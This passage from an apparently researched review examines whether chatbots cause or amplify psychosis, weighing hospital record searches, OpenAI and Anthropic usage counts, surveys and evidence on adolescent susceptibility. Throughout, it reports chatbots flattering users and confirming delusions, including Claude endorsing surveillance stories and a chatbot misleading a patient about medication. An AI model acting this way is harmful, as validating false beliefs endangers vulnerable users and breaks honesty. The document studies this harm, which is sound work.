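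A fair test would compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little, and Buck and Maheux's results show why that is difficult. In their sample, 47% of those who used chatbots several times a day were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users. If 10 million people worldwide used chatbots very heavily, they would have 2,660 first episodes of psychosis a year at the average rate. If they were already twice as prone to psychosis, they would have 5,320, and the extra 2,660 would look like harm from chatbots even if chatbots had caused none of them.

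When Torous began reading about AI psychosis, he expected a wave of patients at his hospital in Boston, but "the wave never came". He and his colleagues do not see people coming in and saying that AI caused their illness, and he is comfortable saying that AI is very rarely the catalyst.

His observation is evidence against a large increase but doesn't rule out a small one. At a service that normally sees 100 first episodes a year, a doubling would be hard to miss. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, the service would see 110, and nobody would notice because the number varies by about 10 from year to year through chance alone. Across a billion users, the same increase would mean more than 26,000 additional people falling ill each year.

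Clinics may also overlook cases. People often don't think they are ill during a psychotic episode, so few would volunteer that a chatbot had made them ill. When someone does mention a chatbot, staff may not follow it up, as happened with the Danish patient. Even so, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper from April 2026, reports that many clinicians see a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Some people never reach a clinic. A psychiatry resident commenting on *Folie à Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the typical examples were not people who would be expected in an emergency room. Allan Brooks may be one of them. If such cases are common, counting patients will miss much of the harm, though that harm may fall short of psychosis.

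### Why technology turns up in delusions

AI can feature in many delusions without increasing the number of people who have them. Older delusions about radio and television suggest that people often use the technology of their day to account for experiences they can't otherwise explain. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a 2026 review, describes patients who thought that social media platforms were reading their thoughts or choosing posts to harass them. If chatbots were only replacing older technologies in delusions, delusions about AI would become more common and those about older devices rarer, but the total would stay the same.

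Unlike a radio, though, a chatbot replies. Even *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, which stresses the history, accepts that this makes it easier for a chatbot to collude with a delusion. This supports the amplifier role more than the catalyst role, because a delusion must exist before a chatbot can collude with it.

### The replies, or the lost sleep and drugs

Even if heavy chatbot use preceded illness more often than chance would explain, the chatbot's replies might not be the cause. Torous says that when AI seems to have been the catalyst, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. An absorbing video game could lead to the same loss of sleep and isolation.

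However, lost sleep can be part of how a chatbot causes harm rather than a rival explanation. This is the case if a woman stays awake because the conversation is so gripping, but not if a stimulant was keeping her awake anyway. The difference matters for prevention, because making a chatbot less sycophantic would do little for someone whose main problem was talking to it until dawn, while limiting night-time use might help a lot.

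The chatbot's replies are easiest to suspect as a cause when the usual other causes, such as lost sleep or drugs, are absent. This was roughly true of the Danish patient, who mostly slept normally and took no drugs. By contrast, Ms. A's second episode followed lost sleep and arose with little encouragement from ChatGPT. Too few other cases are described in this much detail to say which of the two is typical.

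If a log shows that the chatbot introduced an idea the user had never mentioned, and the user later repeats it as fact, the chatbot's reply must have shaped the delusion. It may not have made the person any more deluded, since someone developing psychosis can build an equally firm belief from a sermon or a song. The experiments on sycophancy avoid this problem by assigning replies at random, which makes sleep and drug use the same on average in each group, but they measured ordinary opinions, not psychosis.

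After he recovered, the man in Shah and Morrin's report gave the same prompt to a different language model, which advised him to see a doctor or other health professional. He could have received a better answer while he was ill, but it is less certain that he would have listened, because he was ignoring the same advice from his family, friends and doctors.

### Whether less use would have meant less harm

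Doctors sometimes restrict a patient's chatbot use, which gives a rough test of the last premise. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) gives the original account of the 19-year-old who confided in a chatbot called Noah. He and his doctors agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and limit his use to short, supervised tasks. Over about three months, he used the chatbot less and his delusions weakened. He told his doctors he was disappointed in the chatbot for misleading him about his medication.

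But the rest of his treatment, including the switch to long-acting injections, changed at the same time. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas observe that his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections. Getting better could also have reduced his chatbot use, since he would have had less to discuss once he stopped believing he had a secret mission. The injections also removed the daily decision that Noah had been influencing. The case is therefore stronger evidence of harm from bad advice about medication than of harm from hours of conversation.

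*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of milder harms. The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. This includes voice, which Torous suspects may add to the risk of harm.

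Regardless of their assigned condition, participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. The trial did not assign the amount of use, so this does not prove that cutting down helps. Lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often, as people at risk of psychosis may also do. Participants who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it also tended to be more dependent on it, but the dependence could have come first.

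The trial also provides little evidence about psychosis. At the average rate, we would expect about 0.02 first episodes among 981 people in four weeks. Even if the chatbot had multiplied that risk by ten, the researchers would have had only about a one in five chance of seeing at least one case.

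## How often serious harm occurs, and why it can be rare yet severe

The largest counts of possible harm so far come from the records of two hospital systems and from chatbot companies. These counts measure very different things, so comparing their percentages can be misleading even when the percentages match.

### Patients in Tennessee and Denmark

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the hospital's records after noticing more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 people received mental health care at the centre between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The team linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them, or about one patient in 7,700.

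The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* found these patients by searching records of more than 578,000 visits for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". The researchers then discarded records unrelated to AI and patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis, which left 73 people. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into groups.

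| Group | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use had worsened the symptoms | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), as the object of the delusion in six and as a catalyst in three. *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026) lists the remaining case as a co-author case, while *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) lists it as unclassified.

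Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in a first episode are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about experiences that confuse them. A chatbot can supply answers at any hour. But Lee points out that first-episode patients also tend to have a longer first interview, so their chatbot use is more likely to end up in the notes. The neutral group doesn't remove this bias, because a remark about recipes could come from any routine appointment.

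The 73 patients were aged 17 to 81, with a median age of 32. The 28 whose symptoms had worsened were significantly younger than the others, with a median age of 27.5 according to Lee. Psychosis often begins in the late teens or twenties, so a group with many first episodes would be young even if chatbots had no effect. No one in the sample was under 17, so the study can't show whether adolescents are at greater risk.

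*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar search by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million residents. They scanned more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, which they got by asking ChatGPT how people most often misspell its name.

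The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and agreed on 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Delusions had worsened in 11 of these patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and five involved patients with eating disorders who used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few others had worsening mania or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to understand their symptoms, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Petrova does not report the patients' ages.

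The 38 patients make up about 0.07% of the total, five times the Vanderbilt rate. Most of the gap comes from the Danish study's broader definition of harm. Counting only the 11 patients with worsened delusions gives 0.02%, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since the Danish search did not include "AI" or the names of other chatbots, and it ended ten months earlier.

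### Why medical notes miss cases

These counts include a patient only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, a clinician wrote it down, and the note contained one of the search terms. As a hypothetical example, if half of the affected patients mentioned the chatbot, clinicians recorded half of those conversations, and the search found four-fifths of the notes, the count would include one in five cases. The Danish hospitals did not routinely ask about chatbots, and Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". The counts also exclude anyone who never saw a psychiatrist.

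Some of the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use may have used a chatbot without telling anyone. Even if all 28 had done so and become worse as a result, the total would only double, to 56 patients or 0.026%. Patients whose notes don't mention AI at all could change the result far more, but nobody knows how many of them had a chatbot involved in their illness.

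Notes can also produce false cases. When a note records that a man talks to ChatGPT all night, a rater still has to decide whether the conversations made him worse. The Vanderbilt team's scheme for making that decision has not been clinically validated. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, the preprint of the Danish study, refers only to reports "compatible with" harm.

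Both rates also depend heavily on the denominator, so a risk can look negligible across a whole hospital and still matter to the patients most exposed to it. Most people in mental health care have conditions such as depression or anxiety and have never been psychotic. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 600 of the Vanderbilt patients had a first episode of psychosis during the study. The 17 first-episode patients in the chatbot group would be nearly 3% of them, about 200 times the headline rate.

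### GPT-4o, growing use or greater awareness

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so if cases had been spread evenly over time, only 16 would have come after it. Bergson and colleagues note that the timing coincides with the model's well-documented sycophancy.

However, chatbot use was not even over time. If patients used chatbots four times as much, on average, after the release as before it, that growth alone would put about 24 of the 28 cases in the later period. A fourfold difference is plausible for a product that appeared in late 2022 and had 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

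Clinicians were also paying more attention. The Danish records show a clear increase in notes about possible harm, and in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. The Vanderbilt researchers began their search because colleagues had already noticed such patients. After the press coverage of 2025, psychiatrists would have been more likely to ask patients about their conversations with ChatGPT.

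The records don't identify the model well enough to settle the matter. ChatGPT was the matching search term for only 15 of the 28 patients, and a patient who mentions ChatGPT to a nurse may not know which model they used. Two comparisons would help, though both would be rough with only 28 patients. If greater use and awareness explain the timing, notes about neutral chatbot use should have become more common at the same rate as notes about harm. If GPT-4o was a major cause, new cases per user should have fallen after GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in 2025. The replayed chat logs, in which GPT-4o endorsed delusions far more often than a later model, are better evidence against GPT-4o than the dates are.

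### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

Companies can see conversations that never come up in a clinic. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many weekly users show signs of a crisis. The last column of the table applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users that the company's chief executive had recently announced, a figure cited in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

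| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

A user can show more than one sign, so adding these numbers would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

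Many of the 560,000 may be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to flag some harmless conversations to catch a useful share of the rare ones it is looking for. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds 240,000 people, who might include novelists or people joking about being the Messiah. The total is 560,000, as in the table, but 43% of those flagged are well. The error rates are invented, but they show that a detector can be right about almost every healthy user even when many of the people it flags are healthy.

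The 560,000 figure also counts people who show signs, whatever the cause. At the average rate Jongsma and colleagues found, about 4,100 of 800 million people would have a first episode in any given week, with or without chatbots. Most of the people OpenAI flagged must therefore have been ill for longer, been manic, or not been ill. Those with a long-standing illness use ChatGPT for the same reasons as anyone else, and some probably get good advice from it.

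A weekly figure can't easily be turned into a yearly one either. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to just over 3.6%, if different people do each week.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe on measures including "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. On this measure, 0.076% of conversations were rated severe, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

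In the worst of these conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of surveillance over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, users believed they were prophets. But across moderate and severe conversations together, the most common subject of distortion was what another person was thinking or feeling. A chatbot that calls a user's former boyfriend a narcissist after hearing one side of the story may be doing harm even though the user is not psychotic.

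The team also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. That figure includes conversations rated only moderate, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the severe conversations did damage. The true rate could be higher than 0.048%, since people who act on bad advice don't always come back to report it.

The ratings are fairly imprecise. More than 95% came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe counts as agreement. A modest tendency to rate too high would greatly inflate a category as small as 0.076%. The average also depends on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and under 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm in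 the study, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A companion app that nobody uses for programming could have a much higher average even if it replied in the same way as Claude.

Moderate and severe problems also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, and the kind of user who submits ratings may have changed. None of these users were talking to GPT-4o, so the increase is another reason to be careful about attributing the Vanderbilt trend to one model.

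### Why the percentages can't be compared

Three of the four main rates are close to 0.07%, which is a coincidence.

| Data | Rate | Share of what | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt records | 0.013% | Mental health patients | 40 months | Raters judge that a chatbot worsened psychosis |
| Danish records | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients | 34 months | Possible harm of any psychiatric kind |
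| ChatGPT | 0.07% | Active users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Claude | 0.076% | Conversations | One week | The chatbot confirms a delusion or fabricates information |

A woman with schizophrenia might ask a chatbot every evening whether her neighbours are poisoning her, always get a calm, sensible answer, and never mention the conversations to her doctor. OpenAI's method would count her once a week. Anthropic's would not count her, because the chatbot did not confirm the delusion, and neither hospital search would find her. If the chatbot began to agree with her and she started a new conversation each evening, Anthropic's method would count seven conversations a week. The hospital searches would still miss her unless she told someone.

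None of these figures is an incidence, which would be the number of new cases among chatbot users over a stated time. One of the few attempts to estimate it comes from a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked readers in 2025 whether they, or any of their relatives, co-workers or 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. He didn't reveal the subject beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each of them was answering for about 150 people:

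77 / (4,156 × 150) = 77 / 623,400, or about 1 in 8,000.

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 people a year, since chatbots had been popular for only about a year. In about a tenth of the cases described clearly enough to classify, someone with no known risk factor had become fully psychotic, so he estimated the rate of such cases at 1 in 100,000. To check the method, he asked how many people in the same circle were identical twins or named Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates.

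That check is clever, but respondents are much more likely to know a friend's name than to know that the friend has delusions. If they would have noticed AI psychosis in only 30 of their 150 contacts, the rate would be five times as high, or about 1 in 1,600. Blog readers who follow AI closely may also have friends who aren't typical of the population. Alexander presents the result as an order-of-magnitude guess, and it shouldn't be treated as more precise than that.

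Surveys of clinicians are even harder to interpret. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that 31 of 93 members who answered in early 2026 had met a relevant case. The question was about patients whose beliefs or symptoms had been influenced by AI, but the summary describes the 31 as having met someone who used AI for mental health purposes, which is much more common. Even if all 31 had met a patient whose beliefs or symptoms were influenced by AI, the rate among patients could still be low. If each clinician had seen 500 patients, a rate of about one in 1,200 would be enough for a third of clinicians to have met at least one such patient.

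### Conditions that have to coincide

Most people who receive flattering replies stay well, probably because flattery does serious damage only in combination with other factors. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that a user's vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with traits of the chatbot, such as sycophancy. Stephan Taylor, chair of psychiatry at Michigan Medicine, gives a similar account in Gavin's *AI and psychosis*. In his experience, psychosis often starts when an already vulnerable person goes through something like a bereavement or taking a strong drug for the first time. He thinks a chatbot could be a new trigger of this kind, though at the time he had heard of such cases but had not treated one.

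A requirement for several conditions at once reduces the numbers quickly. Suppose that 1 in 100 users is prone to psychosis, 1 in 50 uses a chatbot intensively, and 1 in 20 meets nobody who corrects a false belief. These numbers are invented. If the conditions are independent, so that having one makes the others no more or less likely, the share of users with all three is

1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/100,000.

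Among a billion users, that is 10,000 people. Not all of them would come to harm, and some of those who did would have fallen ill anyway.

The conditions are probably not independent. The general rule is to multiply the share of users who are prone by the share of *prone* users who use a chatbot intensively, and then by the share of *prone, intensive* users who meet no correction. In the survey of young Americans described earlier, people at elevated risk of psychosis were about twice as likely to use chatbots several times a day, so 1 in 25 may be a better guess than 1 in 50 for the middle number. A prone person who spends every evening with a chatbot may also have few people left to disagree with them. If 1 in 4 of this group meets no correction, the calculation becomes

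1/100 × 1/25 × 1/4 = 1/10,000.

That is 100,000 people among a billion, ten times as many as before, although none of the three conditions has become more common among users overall. The maximum is 10 million people, or 1 in 100, if every prone user also meets the other two conditions. We therefore can't reliably estimate how many people meet all three conditions just from how common each one is.

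Links between conditions can also lower the figure. Someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years may have a sister who recognises the early signs and a clinic to call. In a first episode, relatives may mistake the same signs for enthusiasm or stress, and the person is unlikely to be on medication. This could partly explain why first episodes were so common among the 28 Vanderbilt patients, though the study did not test this guess.

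Survey reports of harm fit better with the view that each of the three conditions raises the risk, and several together raise it a great deal, than with the view that all three are necessary. If all three were necessary, almost every case would show them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, of which only 32.4% mention an earlier mental illness, 22.7% intensive use and 15.7% loss of sleep. The true shares are probably higher, though, because people leave things out of survey answers and can be prone to psychosis without ever having been ill. Also, only 55.1% of the reports clearly involve delusions, and other harms may need other conditions.

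### Why the rare cases can go so far

If nobody corrects a false belief at the start, probably nobody will a month later either. A friend who laughs at a grand theory on the third day may prevent everything that would have followed. Most people have such a friend, but without one, a person's false belief can develop much further before anything stops it.

Alexander describes another mechanism, based on bipolar disorder. Most people who lose a night's sleep are more tired the next day and catch up. In a few people, each lost night instead makes them less tired, until they hardly sleep at all. He suggests that delusions may work similarly. A man who believes he has made a great discovery is too excited to sleep, so he thinks less clearly and more easily believes something stranger the next night.

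Simple arithmetic shows how such a loop could leave most people almost unharmed but put a few in hospital. Suppose a disturbance of size 1 causes a further disturbance of size *g*, which causes one of size *g*², and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *g*), which is 2 when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it, such as a relative, a hospital or exhaustion. Two people with similar habits could therefore end up in very different states because one is slightly more prone to the loop, or because one chatbot is slightly more encouraging. Nobody has measured *g* in a real person, and a real illness would not follow such a simple rule.

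*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in the illness of a man who had taken psilocybin and ketamine. Removing any one of these factors might have shortened the episode, so a factor can matter a good deal without being the main cause.

### Whether harm looks severe because mild cases go unseen

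The severity of a case is best judged by its outcomes, such as hospital care, lost work, violence or death, rather than by how strange the belief was. Someone can be certain that he has overturned modern physics and still keep his job, while a much more ordinary suspicion about a neighbour can lead to an assault.

By this standard, many reported cases are severe, including the hospitalisations and suicides in the Human Line Project's collection. But people contact a support group, a lawyer or a journalist because something terrible has happened. Many more people may have a bad few weeks and recover without ever reporting it.

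If so, a sample that doesn't depend on publicity should contain many mild cases. Alexander's survey comes closest to such a sample. He could classify 60 of the cases that readers described:

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia, from before the AI use | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and odd new ideas in a person who otherwise stayed mostly normal | 16 |
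| No known risk factor, and what looked like full psychosis | 6 |

Among people with no known risk factor, those with odd ideas outnumbered those with full psychosis by 16 to 6. The people with odd ideas might have taken up crystals or a mathematical theory, or decided that the AI had awoken, and hardly any of them would have appeared in a newspaper or hospital record. The survey must also have missed many of the mildest cases, because a friend had to notice that something was wrong. But respondents were describing other people's lives from memory, and they may not have known about an earlier illness or hospital stay.

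Clinicians describe mild harm too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* mentions compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, even when the chatbot has written nothing overtly unsafe. It also describes "spiritual awakening" experiences that can be deeply destabilising, though nobody recognises them as mental illness. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes the term "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" for everything from effects too mild for a diagnosis to full psychosis.

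Mild harm is therefore probably more common than the published cases suggest, as the rival explanation holds. Suppose chatbots put 1,000 people in hospital and caused 9,000 others a few weeks of mild distress. If half of the severe cases but only 1% of the mild ones became publicly known, there would be 500 severe cases and 90 mild ones on record. About 85% of known cases would be severe, compared with 10% of all cases. These numbers are invented, but uneven reporting of this kind could make a harm that is usually mild look usually severe.

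Counting the missing mild cases would raise the estimated rate of harm overall, while the known severe cases would remain just as numerous and serious. It would also change the advice drawn from these cases, since a large group with mild problems would give families and clinicians more chances to step in early.

Severe cases also go uncounted, and some outcomes are much easier to trace to a chatbot than others. A hospital stay produces notes that someone can search, but a lost job usually leaves no record of the person's chatbot use. After a death, the connection may be discovered only if someone searches the person's phone, as Adam Raine's parents did, so a family that can't unlock the phone may never learn of it.

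## Reasons to expect the young to be more susceptible, or less

None of the counts of harm gives a rate by age, so expectations about young people rest mostly on research into development and mental illness, most of which did not involve chatbots.

### What "more susceptible" means

Susceptibility is how much a given exposure raises a person's risk of harm. Exposure means how much, for how long and in what way the person uses a chatbot. Adolescents are more susceptible than adults if the same use raises their risk more.

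Differences in exposure, background risk or the consequences of illness can be mistaken for differences in susceptibility. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a day may come to more harm than a 40-year-old who uses it for 20 minutes, because of the extra hours. People aged 21 develop psychosis more often than people aged 50, with or without chatbots. An illness can also have worse consequences at some ages. Miettunen, Immonen and colleagues (2018), in *The Age of Onset of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, report that adults who fell ill earlier in life tend to have more relapses and to cope less well at work and socially. These worse outcomes don't mean that young people are more likely to fall ill.

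*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) calls someone who would fall ill with or without the exposure "doomed", and someone who would fall ill only if exposed "causative". A group with high background risk contains many doomed people, while a highly susceptible group contains many causative ones. There may also be "preventative" people, who would fall ill only if not exposed, such as a lonely teenager whom a chatbot persuades to see a doctor in time, so any measured effect is the balance of harm and benefit.

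Even with this definition, the answer can depend on the scale. Suppose heavy chatbot use has the following effect on yearly cases of some illness per 100,000 people. The numbers are invented.

| | Adolescents | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without heavy use | 10 | 30 |
| Cases with heavy use | 30 | 60 |
| Ratio | 3 | 2 |
| Added cases | 20 | 30 |

Heavy use triples the adolescents' risk but only doubles the young adults', so adolescents are more susceptible on the ratio scale. But it makes 30 more young adults ill and only 20 more adolescents, so young adults are more susceptible on the difference scale. Igelström and colleagues point out that if age and the exposure both affect the risk, the exposure's effect must differ by age on at least one of the two scales.

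The choice of scale depends on the purpose. A health service deciding where to put staff needs the number of added cases, and *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, describes general agreement that differences suit public health. It describes ratios as better for studying mechanisms in which an early factor makes some people vulnerable and a later one acts on them. Many psychiatrists think of chatbots and psychosis this way. A careful study would report both scales. In the example, adolescents would be more susceptible on both only if heavy use raised their cases from 10 to more than 40.

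### The argument for greater susceptibility

The case for thinking that the young are more susceptible has five premises:

1. Young people more readily credit a chatbot with a mind.
2. They are more sensitive to social approval.
3. They control their impulses less well.
4. They have less knowledge to check a chatbot's claims against.
5. These traits make the same amount of chatbot use more harmful.

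The conclusion depends on the last premise, which people who make this argument often leave out. A trait can be more common in the young but affect only how much they use a chatbot, not how susceptible they are to harm from it.

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 using chatbots, most of which used OpenAI's models. In 20 of them, children formed a social tie with the chatbot, treating it as a friend, a teacher, a teammate or a parent. Only one study found participants treating it as a romantic partner, and they were about 12 or older. Most of the studies were short and tested educational tools, and few included 17-year-olds. The review also left out studies of adults, so it can't show that children are more likely than adults to form these ties.

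Children can know that an AI program is not alive and still believe that it thinks for itself. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, showed 37 American children aged 6 to 10 a program called SmartBot that wrote stories and made pictures. About 95% said that it was not alive and only 22% said that it had feelings, but about half said that it could think for itself. The older children were not clearly more sceptical than the younger ones, though with 37 children a modest trend would be easy to miss. The researchers didn't ask adults these questions, and many adults might also say that an AI thinks for itself.

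*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites four studies which found that children and younger adults attribute human qualities to technology more than older adults do. The studies appeared between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used. They also group children with younger adults, so they give little reason to think that a 15-year-old differs from a 25-year-old.

Believing that a program has a mind could still matter, because it could make the program seem more intelligent. In *The Minds That Matter*, children from the age of six rated a robot with a thinking mind as smarter than one without. In the research on adults described earlier, people who saw a chatbot as intelligent were more likely to change their beliefs. If children reason about chatbots as they do about robots, those who think a chatbot has a mind may trust it more, but nobody has yet connected the two findings.

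The evidence on sensitivity to approval comes from social media. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1.7 million Instagram posts by users estimated to be 13 to 19 or 30 to 39 years old. It measured how strongly a change in the number of likes affected how soon a person posted again. Adolescents' average sensitivity was 44% higher than adults', but people within each age group varied so much that the gap was only 0.08 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would be more sensitive than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time.

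The team also ran an experiment with 194 people on an imitation social media site. When likes became scarce, mood fell about twice as far in participants aged 16 to 20 as in those in their thirties. The difference is probably one of degree, since *Media use and brain development during adolescence* reports that likes activate the same reward region in children, adolescents and adults.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) summarises research on impulse control in which the brain's reward systems mature earlier than the systems that restrain impulses. Adolescents can reason well when they are calm but take more risks when emotions run high or other people are reacting to them. The main studies date from 2005 to 2015, so none of them involved a modern chatbot. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey in which adolescents with poorer self-control were more likely to use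 generative AI, but this finding is about exposure. Weak self-control would increase susceptibility only if it also made the same amount of use more harmful, for instance by making a teenager act at once on bad advice.

The point about knowledge is plausible for children. A nine-year-old has less knowledge than most adults with which to judge a claim about past lives. In the mathematical model of a delusional spiral described earlier, users who start out undecided reach false certainty much sooner than sceptical users, and children are probably undecided about more things. Langer and colleagues found that children were worse than adults at telling AI-made texts and pictures from human ones (49% correct against 59%, where guessing gives 50%). But recognising whether AI made something is a different skill from checking whether it is true, and only 22% of the children believed that SmartBot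 was always right.

Adults also know little about the subjects of many spirals. Allan Brooks, for example, could not check his mathematical theory any better than a bright 16-year-old could.

### The age at which psychosis begins

Psychotic disorders usually begin after 18, which is a reason to expect fewer cases among adolescents. *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (Solmi, Radua and colleagues, 2021) combined 192 studies of 708,561 people who had developed a mental disorder. The table, calculated from its results, shows the share of people with each disorder whose disorder began at a given age.

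| Disorder | Under 14 | 14 to 17 | 18 to 24 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders | 3.0% | 9.3% | 35.5% | 52.2% |
| Acute and transient psychotic disorder | 1.8% | 4.8% | 14.0% | 79.4% |
| Bipolar disorder | 5.1% | 8.6% | 18.3% | 68.0% |
| Depressive disorders | 3.1% | 10.1% | 23.7% | 63.1% |
| Substance use and addictive disorders | 2.9% | 12.3% | 33.6% | 51.2% |

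The age bands have different lengths, so the share of cases that begin in each year of age is a fairer comparison. For psychotic disorders as a whole, that share is about 0.2% per year before 14, 2.3% from 14 to 17, and 5.1% from 18 to 24. If heavy chatbot use multiplied the risk by the same factor at every age, it would add about twice as many cases per user among young adults as among adolescents, and very few among children.

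The most vulnerable age also depends on which illness chatbots trigger. Some of the reported cases look more like mania or a brief psychosis than like schizophrenia. The median age of onset is 33 for bipolar disorder and 35 for acute and transient psychotic disorder, although the second figure comes from only two samples. If chatbots mainly trigger episodes like these, people in their thirties would be at least as vulnerable as students.

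However, these ages describe background risk, and low background risk does not guarantee low susceptibility. Nagata and colleagues note that the early, milder stage of a psychotic illness often occurs in adolescence. A 16-year-old on course for a diagnosis at 20 may already have odd suspicions that a chatbot can agree with. Few people fall ill at 16, possibly because common triggers, such as heavy drug use or leaving home, tend to come later. If so, a chatbot that acted as an earlier trigger could bring some illnesses forward by several years. Solmi and colleagues' search ended in May 2020, so their data can't show whether this is happening.

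Children under 13 can have passing psychotic experiences, such as briefly hearing a voice, without having or ever developing a disorder. Such experiences are more common than psychotic disorders even in adults. In *Affective Instability and Regular Cannabis Use During Adolescence*, a study that followed people from birth, 2.8% reported psychotic experiences at age 24 and 1.2% had developed a psychotic disorder.

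A chatbot could prolong such an experience. If a ten-year-old hears a voice one night and her father tells her she was probably half asleep, she may forget it within a week. A chatbot that asks what the voice wanted could give her a reason to listen for it again. This is a conjecture. Counting strange beliefs in children would be a poor way to test it, because many of those beliefs would have passed anyway and some would be pretend play.

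### Parents, privacy and money

A child's circumstances may offer some protection. A parent can take away a phone at bedtime, and a teacher may notice that a pupil has stopped handing in work. An adult who lives alone can talk to a chatbot late into the night for weeks before anyone notices. Adults are also more likely to have savings they could spend on a supposed discovery, or a job they could quit.

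Parents often don't know what a teenager says to a chatbot. UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* cites a study in which 63% of teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice hadn't told anyone about it. Parents may notice the effects without knowing about the conversations. Sewell Setzer's parents saw him withdraw and found him a therapist, but he still died.

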